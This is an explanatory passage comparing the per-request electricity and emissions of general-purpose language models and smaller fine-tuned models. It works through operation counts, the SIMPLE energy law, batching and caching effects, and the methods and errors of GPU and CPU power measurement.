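# Energy and carbon per request: general-purpose language models compared with smaller fine-tuned models

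## What is compared, and in which units

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to process new text. Each use of a trained model, called inference, takes electricity, and the amount depends on the model. Many tasks can be done with either a general-purpose model or a fine-tuned one. A *general-purpose model*, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks, and a written instruction, called a *prompt*, specifies which one. A *fine-tuned model* has had further training on examples of one task and usually does only that task.

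A widely repeated claim is that a general-purpose model uses more electricity per request than a model fine-tuned for the job, and so causes more emissions. The claim dates from 2023 and comes from a study published as *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2024). Two of the researchers worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, and the third at the Allen Institute for AI. The abstract adds that the gap persists "even when controlling for the number of model parameters", that is, between models of similar size. This addition is the contentious part, because it implies that generality itself increases energy use, beyond the effect of size.

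### One review, two ways

Suppose a shop wants to know whether each customer review is positive or negative. One review reads, "The kettle leaked on the second morning."

Any language model starts by splitting the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). The kettle review comes to eight or nine tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which transform them using the model's *parameters*, or weights, the numbers set during training. Small models have tens of millions of parameters, and large ones have hundreds of billions.

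The shop could use an *encoder model* such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. An encoder reads the whole text in one pass, and its representation of each token can depend on the tokens both before and after it. It outputs a vector or a label, not prose. BERT's developers trained it by hiding words in ordinary text and having it predict them. This teaches the model a good deal about language but nothing about the shop's labels, so someone then fine-tunes it by adding a small final layer with one output per label, running labelled reviews through the model, and adjusting the weights until the outputs match the labels.

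Small models fine-tuned to classify sentiment are easy to find. NLP Town's *bert-base-multilingual-uncased-sentiment* is a BERT model that the company fine-tuned on about 629,000 product reviews in six languages. It predicts a rating of one to five stars. On English reviews, it matches the customer's rating exactly 67% of the time and is within one star 95% of the time. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2* classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and gets 91.3% of them right.

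For the kettle review, the final layer of such a model might give "negative" a score of 2 and "positive" a score of −1. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{negative}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{-1}} \approx 0.95$$

The label is "negative", and the job is over after one pass through the network.

The shop could instead use a *decoder model*, the type behind today's chatbots, which writes its answer one token at a time. The shop does no training. It sends the model a prompt that contains the review, preceded by this instruction: "Is this customer review positive or negative? Answer with one word." Giving a model instructions without any examples is called *zero-shot prompting*. The instruction here is longer than the review, and the model has to process both.

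The work then falls into two phases. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) model them separately in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* because their energy use grows differently. During *prefill*, the model processes the entire input in parallel and stores intermediate results for every token so that it need not compute them again. During *decode*, it generates the output by scoring every entry in its token list as a possible next token, picking one, appending it to the text and repeating until it picks a special token that marks the end. A decoder has to generate tokens even when the answer is a single label, as Valdes Gonzalez (2026) points out in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*. It may also generate many more than the shop needs, because some models work through the problem in *reasoning tokens* before they answer. A model could generate hundreds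 of these for a request about a leaking kettle.

An advantage of the decoder is that the shop can start using it immediately, without labelled reviews or a training run. The shop can also use the same model to draft replies to customers, which the encoder cannot do. The amount of labelled data needed to train a task-specific model varies a lot. Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, trained simple classifiers on only 189 public submissions about a German nuclear waste repository, to sort them into 14 topics. Encoders are still widely used. The standard version of BERT was downloaded 90 million times from Hugging Face in March 2025, according to Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) in *Seq vs Seq*.

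### Joules, watt-hours and grams

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine uses energy. A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second, so a processor that draws 300 watts for two seconds uses 600 joules. Electricity meters use larger units. A watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousand watt-hours.

*From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) reports that one 256-token run of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, used 943 joules (0.262 Wh) on a small computer board. A 50 Wh battery could power at most 191 such runs. Popular accounts often convert such figures into smartphone charges, but the conversion varies. Luccioni and colleagues count a full charge as 22 Wh, while an earlier version of their paper used 12 Wh, the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure at the time. The same measurement can therefore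 convert to two quite different numbers of charges.

Studies divide their energy totals in different ways. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues define energy per token as the energy of the whole request divided by the number of output tokens. This works well for long chatbot answers but badly for the kettle review. An encoder outputs no tokens, and the decoder needs only one or two, so the energy per token includes all the energy used to read the prompt, divided by just one or two. *Energy per request* is the fairer unit for comparing the two models. Many papers report it per thousand requests, and 1 kWh per thousand requests equals 1 Wh per request.

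The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* uses the same idea. It expresses software emissions as a rate per "functional unit", and whoever does the calculation picks the unit that best describes how the application scales. For the shop, that would be one classified review. The foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* announces an extension of the method to AI systems.

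Getting from electricity to emissions takes two more factors:

$$\text{emissions per request} = \text{energy per request} \times \text{overhead} \times \text{carbon intensity}$$

The overhead covers cooling, power conversion and everything else a data centre runs besides its computers. Operators express it as *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the building's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. The industry average is 1.52, according to the Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), and large new sites routinely report 1.3 or lower.

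*Carbon intensity* is the weight of greenhouse gas that power stations emit for each kilowatt-hour they generate. The usual unit is grams of CO2-equivalent, which converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* gives a world average of 435 grams for 2025, counting only carbon dioxide. The energy think tank Ember gives 458 grams of CO2-equivalent for the same year, according to Down To Earth's article *Clean energy meets entire global demand growth as renewables overtake coal*.

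Take an invented request that uses 360 joules, or 0.1 Wh, at the computer. With the average overhead of 1.52, the data centre draws 0.152 Wh, which is 0.000152 kWh. Multiplying by 435 grams gives 0.066 grams of carbon dioxide, so a million such requests would emit 66 kilograms. The location changes the answer considerably:

| Electricity supply in 2025 | Carbon intensity (g CO2 per kWh, IEA) | Emissions from the 0.1 Wh request (g CO2) |
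|---|---|---|
| European Union | 170 | 0.026 |
| World average | 435 | 0.066 |
| China | 530 | 0.081 |
| India | 695 | 0.106 |

When two models run in the same data centre, the last two factors cancel, so a model that uses a tenth of the energy also produces a tenth of the emissions. But if the shop runs the small model in India and the large model runs in the European Union, a small model that needs a tenth of the energy lowers emissions by a factor of only about 2.4, assuming equal overheads. A ratio of emissions therefore compares the models themselves only if both used the same electricity supply. The calculation leaves out *embodied emissions*, which come from making the hardware and the buildings. Its result also depends on the *system boundary*, the list of equipment whose electricity counts toward the request.

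### Three comparisons in one claim

The shop is probably choosing between a model like DistilBERT, which has around 70 million parameters, and a commercial chatbot with perhaps a thousand times as many or more. If the chatbot uses more electricity, there are at least three possible reasons, which the claim about general-purpose models tends to combine.

Models differ in size, and a larger model does more arithmetic for each token, whatever its training was for. Both general-purpose and fine-tuned models can be small or large. The smallest general-purpose model that Luccioni and colleagues tested has 222 million parameters, fewer than some fine-tuned encoders. Barolo cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which fine-tuned existing models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 examples from its flagship model to pass on that model's skill at reasoning. Developers of general-purpose models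 also fine-tune them, on a great many tasks at once, so that they follow instructions. The claim therefore depends on whether the further training aimed at one task.

A model's size can mean its total parameters or its *active parameters*, the ones it uses for a given token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only some of the network, so the active parameters are fewer than the total. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 30 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found that it used less than a third as much energy per token as a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family that uses all its parameters for every token. A comparison by total parameters would treat the two models as nearly the same size.

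Another possible reason is generality, which only a *size-matched comparison*, between models with about the same number of parameters, can isolate. This is hard because ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but barely changes their number, so a decoder fine-tuned on reviews does practically the same arithmetic as before if the input and output stay the same. Any gap that remains at equal size must come from things that usually accompany specialisation: a shorter prompt, a shorter answer, or an encoder in place of a decoder. Whether to attribute that gap to generality is partly a matter of definition, since a fine-tuned decoder that still writes out "negative" is specialised but has few of these savings.

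Models of equal size can also differ in quality. Weller and colleagues write that earlier comparisons of encoders with decoders used models that also differed in training data and training method. They therefore built pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, that differed only in the training objective and in whether a token can draw on later tokens. They measured accuracy but not energy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, their 400-million-parameter encoder beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder, even after the decoder had received extra training with the encoder's objective. On the film-review sentences, their encoders scored from 91.2% at the smallest size to 97.1% at the largest. Matching models by accuracy may therefore produce a different pair to compare than matching them by size.

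The remaining reason is the serving arrangement, which includes the hardware, the software and, above all, how busy the machine is. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can work on many requests at the same time. The number of requests processed together is the *batch size*, and the share of the processor's capacity doing useful work is its *utilisation*. A GPU handling a single request still draws a good deal of power while much of it sits idle. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could cut the same model's energy per token to between a third and a fifth of its level with smaller batches. A small model on a quiet server can therefore lose some or all of the energy advantage it would have on a busy one.

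The comparison by Valdes Gonzalez shows how easily several factors can change at once. It tests fine-tuned BERT-type encoders on rented Google servers against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accessed through their vendors' own services. Two of its four datasets consist of film reviews. The encoders were cheaper and faster by one to two orders of magnitude, which is useful to know when choosing between those two options. But the comparison measures price and response time, and prices include profit margins and much else besides electricity. It also cannot show how much of the difference is due to size, specialisation or the way each model was run.

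Researchers can estimate the gap between general-purpose and smaller fine-tuned models from the arithmetic each model performs, or measure it in laboratory tests. Some tests use single requests and others use busy servers, and only some check accuracy. Figures for commercial services and calculations over a model's lifetime help show whether a gap found in the laboratory also exists in actual use.

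## What a request costs according to the arithmetic of the models

Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding the products. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a model with $N$ parameters performs about $2N$ operations per token. The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A model with 350 million parameters needs about 700 million operations per token, or 42 billion for a customer review of 60 tokens.

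A fuller version of the formula adds a term for *attention*, the step in which each token draws on other tokens in the text:

$$\text{operations per token} \approx 2N + 2Lnd$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ the number of tokens in the text, and $d$ the *hidden dimension*, the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model. The extra term is small for short texts. A 350-million-parameter model might have 24 layers and a hidden dimension of 1,024. For a 60-token review, attention then adds about 3 million operations per token to the 700 million. The term is twice as large in an encoder, where every token draws on the whole text, not just the part before it, according to *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021). That is still less than 1% of the total, so an encoder and a decoder of equal size do almost the same amount of arithmetic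 on a short review.

It matters more which parameters go into $N$. Strictly, the formula leaves out the table that holds one vector for each entry in the token list, because looking up a vector takes no arithmetic. But to generate a token, the model has to score every entry, which adds $2Vd$ operations for a list of $V$ entries and a hidden dimension of $d$. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes this term because leaving it out biases estimates for small models. With a hidden dimension of 1,024, a list of 50,000 entries takes up 51 million parameters and a list of 200,000 takes up 205 million. If two models with these lists have 350 million parameters each, the one with the shorter list has about 300 million left for its layers and the other has only 145 million. The first then does about twice as much arithmetic for every token it reads, even though both have the same total number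 of parameters.

### Why output tokens cost more than input tokens

Operation counts are a poor guide to energy use, because a GPU spends far more energy fetching a weight from memory than computing with it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy use of NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, at 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit moved out of memory. A weight is usually 16 bits, so fetching it takes about 187 picojoules, while using it for one token takes about 1. The paper's estimates for whole requests overstate the arithmetic because they assume six operations per parameter per token, which is the count for training. Training includes a second pass to work out how to adjust the weights.

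The energy used per token depends mostly on how many tokens the GPU processes each time it fetches the model's weights from memory. In prefill, the GPU applies each weight it fetches to every input token, so if the input is long enough, fetching adds little and computation limits the speed. In decode, each new token depends on the one before it, so the GPU has to fetch all the weights again for every output token, and most of its arithmetic units are idle while the weights arrive.

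A 60-token review processed on its own leaves most of a large GPU's arithmetic capacity unused, even during prefill. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) list the H100's memory speed as 3.35 trillion bytes per second and its peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second. The peak figure assumes that half the weights are zero, and it halves without that assumption. At the halved rate, the chip could do one weight's arithmetic for about 295 tokens in the time it takes to read that weight. They also timed Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about 1.2 billion parameters, on an H100. The first output token took 25 milliseconds for one 512-token prompt and at most 29 milliseconds for four such prompts together.

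*The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) compares the energy used by input and output tokens on an older GPU, the A100, handling one request at a time. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters first generated a single token, which isolates prefill, and then 128 tokens. Subtracting the first measurement from the second gave the energy used by the additional output tokens. With Hugging Face's standard software, an output token used roughly 150 to 230 times as much energy as an input token. Figures from Vellaisamy and colleagues suggest a similar ratio. Llama-3.2-1B used about 6 joules to process a 512-token prompt and generate the first output token on an H100, and about 2.2 joules for each generated token on the related H200, so generating three tokens took about as much energy as processing the whole prompt.

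Batching changes this, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for every request in the batch. What requests cannot share is the *key–value cache*, the intermediate results that the model stores for each token of a request and consults for every later token. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, express the memory traffic as

$$\text{bytes per output token} = \frac{M}{B} + K(n+1)$$

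where $M$ is the size of the weights in bytes, $B$ the batch size, $K$ the cache size per token and $n$ the number of tokens so far. The added 1 stands for writing the new token's own entry. They checked the reading part of the formula against a GPU's hardware counters for three models, and it was off by less than 0.2% on average.

The 350-million-parameter model has 0.7 gigabytes of weights and might store 0.1 megabytes of cache per token. After 213 tokens, generating each further token moves about 0.72 gigabytes if the request runs alone, and about 0.03 gigabytes per request in a batch of 64, two thirds of which is cache. Increasing the batch size further helps less and less, and with long texts the benefit starts to shrink at smaller batch sizes.

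The energy a request uses depends on time as well as memory traffic. Niu and colleagues fitted four versions of an energy formula for each of three models on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs and tested them on new workloads. The worst error was 35% when the formula used only the bytes moved and 29% when it used only the time per token. It fell to 6% when the formula combined time with total bytes, and to 2% when it also counted the bytes for weights and cache separately. Time matters because a GPU draws what Chung and colleagues call static power for as long as it is on, whatever work it is doing. This power adds more energy to a slow request than to a fast one that moves the same data.

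### The SIMPLE law

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues counted the operations and memory accesses in each step of a decoder, dropped the terms that made little difference, and fitted what remained to measurements. Their SIMPLE law gives the energy of a whole request:

$$E = a\,d^2L\,n_{\text{in}} \;+\; b\,dLR\left(n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}} + \frac{n_{\text{out}}^2}{2}\right) \;+\; (c + e\,dL)\,n_{\text{out}}$$

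| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | energy the GPU uses for the request | in joules |
| $n_{\text{in}}$, $n_{\text{out}}$ | number of input and output tokens | set by the request |
| $d$ | hidden dimension | 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B |
| $L$ | number of layers | 32 in Llama 3.1 8B |
| $R$ | share of attention heads with their own cache | 1/4 in Llama 3.1 8B |
| $a$ | fitted cost of prefill | $3.308 \times 10^{-11}$ |
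| $b$ | fitted cost of reading the cache | $1.041 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| $c$, $e$ | fitted cost of each output token apart from the cache | $-1.866 \times 10^{-3}$ and $2.020 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The first term is the operation count for prefill. A model's layers contain roughly $12d^2L$ weights, so the term is another way of writing the usual count of parameters times tokens.

The second term covers reading the cache. Each output token requires reading the cache entries of all the tokens before it, and adding this up over the whole answer gives the expression in brackets. Because that expression contains a square, doubling the length of a long answer more than doubles its energy. $R$ depends on whether the model's attention heads, the units that run attention in parallel, share a cache. In older models each head keeps its own, so $R = 1$. In Llama 3.1 8B, four heads share one, which cuts this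 term to a quarter.

The last term is a fixed amount per output token for everything else, including the request's share of reading the weights.

The measurements come from the group's earlier *SweetSpot* (2026) and cover 13 decoders with 1 to 9 billion parameters, running on H100 GPUs. All 13 are *dense*, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. The group ran 1,000 requests for each of 49 combinations of input and output length, both ranging from 64 to 4,096 tokens, with about 1,000 requests in progress at a time. The SIMPLE law explains 96.9% of the variation in energy per output token ($R^2 = 0.969$, a different $R$ from the one in the formula), with a mean error of 12%. When the group left out one model, fitted the law to the other twelve and predicted the missing one, the mean error rose only to 13.3%. *SweetSpot* had reached 1.8%, but it needs new measurements for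 every model. A cruder alternative, which assigned one fixed amount of energy to each operation and another to each memory access, was off by 39%.

Under the law, Llama 3.1 8B uses 18 millijoules per input token. An output token takes 25 millijoules plus 0.034 for every token before it, or about 59 after 1,000 tokens. That is about three times as much energy as an input token takes on this busy server, whereas the ratio was 150 or more in the tests by Ruf and Detyniecki. The GPUs and software differ, but most of the change is what one would expect when many requests share the weights.

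The law is less dependable for small models. The coefficient $c$ is negative, which has no physical meaning and only improves the fit between 1 and 9 billion parameters. For a decoder with 12 layers and a hidden dimension of 768, the dimensions of standard BERT, the last term is slightly below zero.

### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Ordinary fine-tuning changes practically nothing but the values of the weights, which don't appear in these formulas. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on product reviews therefore uses the same amount of energy as the original if both run on the same server, receive the same prompt and give equally long answers. The arithmetic is also the same whatever the text means, which is why Vellaisamy and colleagues could give their models random tokens, and Ruf and Detyniecki could repeat a passage until it was the right length. The main exception is that some fine-tuning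 methods leave the original weights alone and add small extra matrices, which take slightly more energy to run unless the developer merges them into the weights.

A general-purpose model therefore uses no more energy per token than a fine-tuned model of the same size. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) makes the broader point that energy per token depends on hardware, serving system and workload as well as on the model. Any gap that Luccioni and colleagues found between general-purpose and fine-tuned models of equal size must come from the number of tokens, the design of the networks or the way the models ran.

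### Where a gap at equal size can come from

A general-purpose model has to process its instructions with every request. Many users also add worked examples to the prompt. Five sample reviews of 60 tokens each, with their labels, would add over 300 tokens to every request. A fine-tuned model has already learned the task from such examples, so it needs only the review.

The form of the answer also affects how much computation a request takes. With two labels and a hidden dimension of 1,024, the final layer of a fine-tuned classifier, called a *label head*, takes about 4,000 operations, while scoring a list of 50,000 tokens takes 100 million. The classifier avoids more computation by stopping after one pass, with no decode phase. Developers can fit a label head to a decoder as well as an encoder. A general-purpose decoder can also answer in a single pass if the software compares the scores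 for "positive" and "negative" at the end of prefill and stops there. Part of the gap is therefore due to how people usually run general-purpose models.

When a general-purpose model generates text, the output may be long, because chat models tend to explain their answers and reasoning can add far more tokens. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues applied their law to Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, on problems from a mathematics competition. Raising the token budget 5.8-fold, from 2,048 to 11,896, increased the predicted energy 25-fold, while accuracy rose from 3% to 46%. The larger budget is well beyond the lengths in the fitted data, although Chung and colleagues measured a 23-fold difference in energy between reasoning and ordinary conversation on a larger model. Few shops need that much reasoning to classify a customer complaint.

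An encoder and a decoder of the same size do nearly the same arithmetic for the same short input. The encoder saves energy because it does not generate text, and a decoder with a label head saves energy for the same reason.

Attention design can affect energy use as much as specialisation does. OPT 1.3B, an older Meta model, keeps a separate cache for every attention head, while Alibaba's Qwen2 1.5B shares one among six heads. With 512 input and 512 output tokens, the SIMPLE law predicts 51 millijoules per output token for OPT and 15 for Qwen2, although Qwen2 is slightly larger and both are general-purpose models. For comparison, the prediction for Llama 3.1 8B is about five times that for Llama 3.2 1B. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) found a similar increase between 1 and 13 billion parameters, but in training. A test that compares an old general-purpose model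 with a modern fine-tuned one could therefore find a threefold gap that has nothing to do with fine-tuning.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the matching further. The amount of arithmetic depends on their active parameters, but the GPUs still have to hold all the parameters. Qwen3-235B-A22B activates 22 billion parameters per token, and Chung and colleagues found that it used more energy per token than a dense model with 32 billion parameters, because it needs more GPUs. Small mixture-of-experts models can use energy inefficiently when a machine is handling few requests. OLMoE-1B-7B activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters, yet Vellaisamy and colleagues measured nine times as much energy per output token as for the dense Llama-3.2-1B when each ran one short request alone. In a batch of 16 with longer prompts, the difference shrank to a factor of 1.6. They attribute the overhead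 to choosing the experts and splitting the work into many small jobs, which leave much of the GPU unused.

Batching can also produce a gap in energy per request if an experimenter groups requests for one model and not for the other. Even using the same batch size for both can favor one model. A model that only processes input gains little from a larger batch once the texts are long enough to fill the GPU, while a model that generates text gains at every generation step.

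### Two models with 350 million parameters

Suppose the shop has a fine-tuned encoder and a general-purpose decoder, each with 350 million parameters, 24 layers and a hidden dimension of 1,024. The encoder reads the 60-token review and outputs a label. The decoder reads the same review plus 150 tokens of instructions and writes 3 tokens, so it processes 213 tokens, about 3.6 times as many. At 700 million operations per token, the decoder performs 149 billion operations and the encoder 42 billion. If the decoder first writes 300 reasoning tokens, its total rises to 513 tokens and 359 billion operations, about 8.6 times as many operations as the encoder.

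The energy a request uses depends on how busy the server is. For a request that runs alone, the H100 figures for operations and memory transfers give a theoretical minimum. Each pass takes 0.065 joules to fetch the weights, plus 0.0004 joules of arithmetic per token. The encoder makes one pass, while the decoder makes three, because prefill already yields the first output token, or 303 with reasoning. For a busy server, the SIMPLE law gives an estimate, with its prefill term used for the encoder and $R = 1$ for the decoder. This extrapolates below the range of the fit, so the results are rough.

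| Request | Operations (billions) | Passes through the weights | Minimum energy alone (J) | Energy on a busy server, SIMPLE law (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label only | 42 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Decoder, 3 output tokens | 149 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Decoder, 300 reasoning tokens and 3 output tokens | 359 | 303 | 20 | 3.9 |

The two energy columns measure different things, so only the ratios within each column mean much. With a three-word answer, the decoder uses three to four times as much energy as the encoder in both columns, close to the ratio of operations. With reasoning, it uses about 230 times as much when it runs alone and about 80 times as much on the busy server, although it performs only 8.6 times as many operations. Running alone, the decoder fetches all its weights for every reasoning token, which uses about 180 times as much energy as the arithmetic done with those weights.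 On the busy server, other requests share the fetch, but each request still reads its own growing cache. If four heads shared a cache, the busy-server ratio would fall from about 80 to about 36.

The easiest processing to avoid is that of the 150 tokens of instructions, which are the same for every review. If they come before the review, the server can process them once and reuse the cached results, which is called *prefix caching*. The decoder then has only 63 new tokens to process, and its energy on the busy server falls from about 4 times the encoder's to about 1.5 times.

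### Long contexts in agentic use

Prefix caching saves less when the model has to consult a long text for every word it writes. This is common in *agentic* use, where a model works through a task in many steps and each step's prompt contains files, earlier results and the record of what the model has done so far. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues took a typical request from logs of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens. Of the input, 63,000 tokens were already in the cache from earlier steps. They compared it with a request that had only the 5,000 new tokens as input, using Llama 3.1 8B in both cases:

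| Request | Prefill (J) | Reading the cache (J) | Total (J) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 input tokens | 89 | 43 | 138 | 1 |
| 68,000 input tokens | 1,208 | 574 | 1,788 | 13.0 |
| 68,000 input tokens, with prefix caching | 89 | 574 | 669 | 4.8 |

The totals include 6 joules for the remaining energy used to generate the output tokens. Prefix caching removes 93% of the prefill energy, but the model still reads the cache for all 68,000 tokens each time it generates a token.

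The baseline understates the gap between agentic requests and ordinary chat. The same paper gives a median of 750 to 1,050 input tokens and 80 to 105 output tokens for ordinary chat. By the SIMPLE law, a request with 1,000 input and 100 output tokens uses about 24 joules, so the agentic request uses about 28 times as much even with caching. The estimate for the uncached request is probably also too low, because the law has no term for attention during prefill. Attention is a small part of the work at the lengths in the data, but at 68,000 tokens, by the group's own operation count for this model, it takes about three times as much arithmetic as the rest of prefill.

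A fine-tuned classifier doesn't need such a context. But comparing the agent's whole task with a single label would be unfair, because the agent does a different job.

### What the formulas leave out

The biggest omission is idle power. For Llama-3.2-1B, the H100 figures for memory transfers imply a minimum of about 0.22 joules per output token when one request runs alone. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured ten times that on the similar H200. In one of their tests, where the GPU spent much of its time waiting for the CPU to issue work, 61% of the energy went into the power the GPU draws when idle with a model loaded, and 14% went into computation. The SIMPLE law does include idle power during a run, because it is based on measurements of the GPUs' total power draw, but those GPUs always had a long queue of requests, which a shop's server does not have at four in the morning.

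All of these formulas also cover only the GPU. Omitting the rest of the machine may not matter much, since *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) found that the CPU and main memory added only marginally to the energy of inference. The formulas leave out cooling and power conversion too. Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over a network at every layer. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) includes network speed and delays in its model of costs, but the SIMPLE law covers only a single GPU. The SIMPLE law also excludes mixture-of-experts models, and its coefficients apply to one type of GPU with one serving program.

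Finally, the SIMPLE law does not include batch size. The group used the same server settings throughout, so the coefficients reflect a nearly full batch. The formula by Niu and colleagues does include batch size, but it covers only decode, must be fitted to each model and GPU, and needs the measured time per token as an input. Neither formula can predict how much energy a small classifier uses on a server that receives a review every few minutes.

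## How a request's electricity and emissions are measured

Most comparisons of general-purpose and fine-tuned models measure electricity use rather than estimate it with formulas, which leave out much of the power a machine draws while it waits. Because no instrument measures a single request directly, researchers measure the power of a component or a whole machine over time, then decide which equipment to count, how to divide the total among requests and how to convert it into emissions.

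### The GPU's own sensor

Most figures for GPU energy come from a sensor that NVIDIA builds into its cards. Programs read it through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) or *nvidia-smi*, a command-line tool that uses NVML.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, studied the power sensors on more than 70 GPUs and checked some of the sensors against an external meter between the power supply and the card. Under a steady load, most readings were within about 5% of the meter's. NVIDIA documents a 5-watt margin of error, but a 5% error on a card drawing 700 watts is 35 watts. The error differed from card to card but was nearly proportional to power on any one card, so it largely cancels when two models are compared on the same GPU.

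Short tasks are harder to measure. The A100's power reading updates every 100 milliseconds but averages only 25 milliseconds of that time, so it misses three quarters of the card's activity. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, while its default reading averages the past second. When Yang and colleagues ran a 325-millisecond program four times on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. They also ran nine real workloads, including BERT, once each, and the energy estimates from the uncorrected readings were off by 39% on average. Repeating each workload for several seconds, adding short delays so that the sensor missed different parts of the workload, and discarding the first readings cut the error to about 5%.

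A small encoder can label a review in a few milliseconds, so a single request may fall between power measurements, or the reading may still reflect the idle time before it. In tests by Yang and colleagues on a gaming GPU, too few repetitions gave energy figures that were far too low. This error makes small, fast models look more efficient relative to decoders that write for several seconds, unless the experimenter runs thousands of requests in a row and divides the total energy by the number of requests.

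Newer GPUs also have a counter that records the total energy they have used. Vellaisamy and colleagues used this counter because power readings averaged over a second are too coarse to measure short runs. They subtracted the total at the start of each run from the total at the end. Yang and colleagues tested the power readings but not the counter, so their error figures do not apply to the counter.

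The program that collects the readings can add its own errors. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 image-recognition networks on an H100 server with a calibrated meter on its power supplies. They tried to query nvidia-smi ten times a second, but in 39% of the training rounds, which lasted about 12 seconds on average, they got ten readings or fewer in total. For single rounds, the correlation with the meter was only 0.64 using nvidia-smi, compared with 0.99 when they read NVML directly. Over whole training runs, nvidia-smi also reached 0.99, so its missing samples mainly affect short measurements.

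### The processor's counter

Intel and AMD processors have built-in energy counters, called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), that update roughly every millisecond (*What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?*, 2026). On Intel servers, one counter covers the processor and another covers the memory attached to it. AMD's first four Zen generations have no memory counter (Raffin and Trystram, *Dissecting the software-based measurement of CPU energy consumption*, 2024). Some laptops also have a counter for total platform power (CodeCarbon, *RAPL Metrics*). Raffin and Trystram found that its readings matched those of an external meter on the three laptops they tested.

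RAPL's accuracy depends on the chip. *Comparison and analysis of software and hardware energy measurement methods* describes an earlier test on Intel's Haswell processors, where readings were generally within 20% of measured power and mostly off by a constant amount. AMD's Zen 2 chips calculate their values from a model instead of measuring them, according to *Energy Efficiency Aspects of the AMD Zen 2 Architecture* (2021). Their readings missed some of the energy used by memory accesses and were well below an external meter's, though the meter also covered more of the machine.

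The processor's energy counter resets to zero after about 60 seconds under heavy load, and a program that reads it too rarely loses everything counted before the reset. Raffin and Trystram found bugs of this kind in many measurement tools. These bugs make a model that runs on the processor appear to use less energy than it does.

### Rated power

Reading RAPL often requires administrator rights, which users of a shared cluster may not have. Researchers then use the processor's *thermal design power* instead, the amount of heat its cooling system has to handle. They multiply this rating by the running time and sometimes by the processor's utilisation, as Zschache and Hartwig did for the CPUs in their tests.

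They warn that the method may overestimate CPU energy. In *MLPerf Power*, an industry benchmark for energy efficiency, Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) call such ratings gross overestimates in many cases. Overestimating CPU power mostly inflates the figures for small models, because a simple classifier may run entirely on the CPU, while a large language model uses most of its energy on GPUs that have a sensor. If the rating is too high, the true gap between the two is larger than the published one.

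A rating can also be too low. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on a workstation with a gaming GPU, using a camera to record the readings from a cheap energy meter. A fixed estimate of 300 watts was too high for the smallest models and too low for the largest, which drew up to 534 watts at the wall. The errors reached about 40% in both directions. Because a fixed rating assigns the same power to every model, it reflects only differences in running time and understates the gap between small and large models.

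### CodeCarbon and Zeus

*CodeCarbon* is a free program that reads GPU power through NVML and CPU power through RAPL, estimates memory power from the amount of memory installed, and multiplies the total energy by the carbon intensity of the local grid. According to Kocher and colleagues, it takes a reading every 15 seconds by default, which suits long runs better than single requests.

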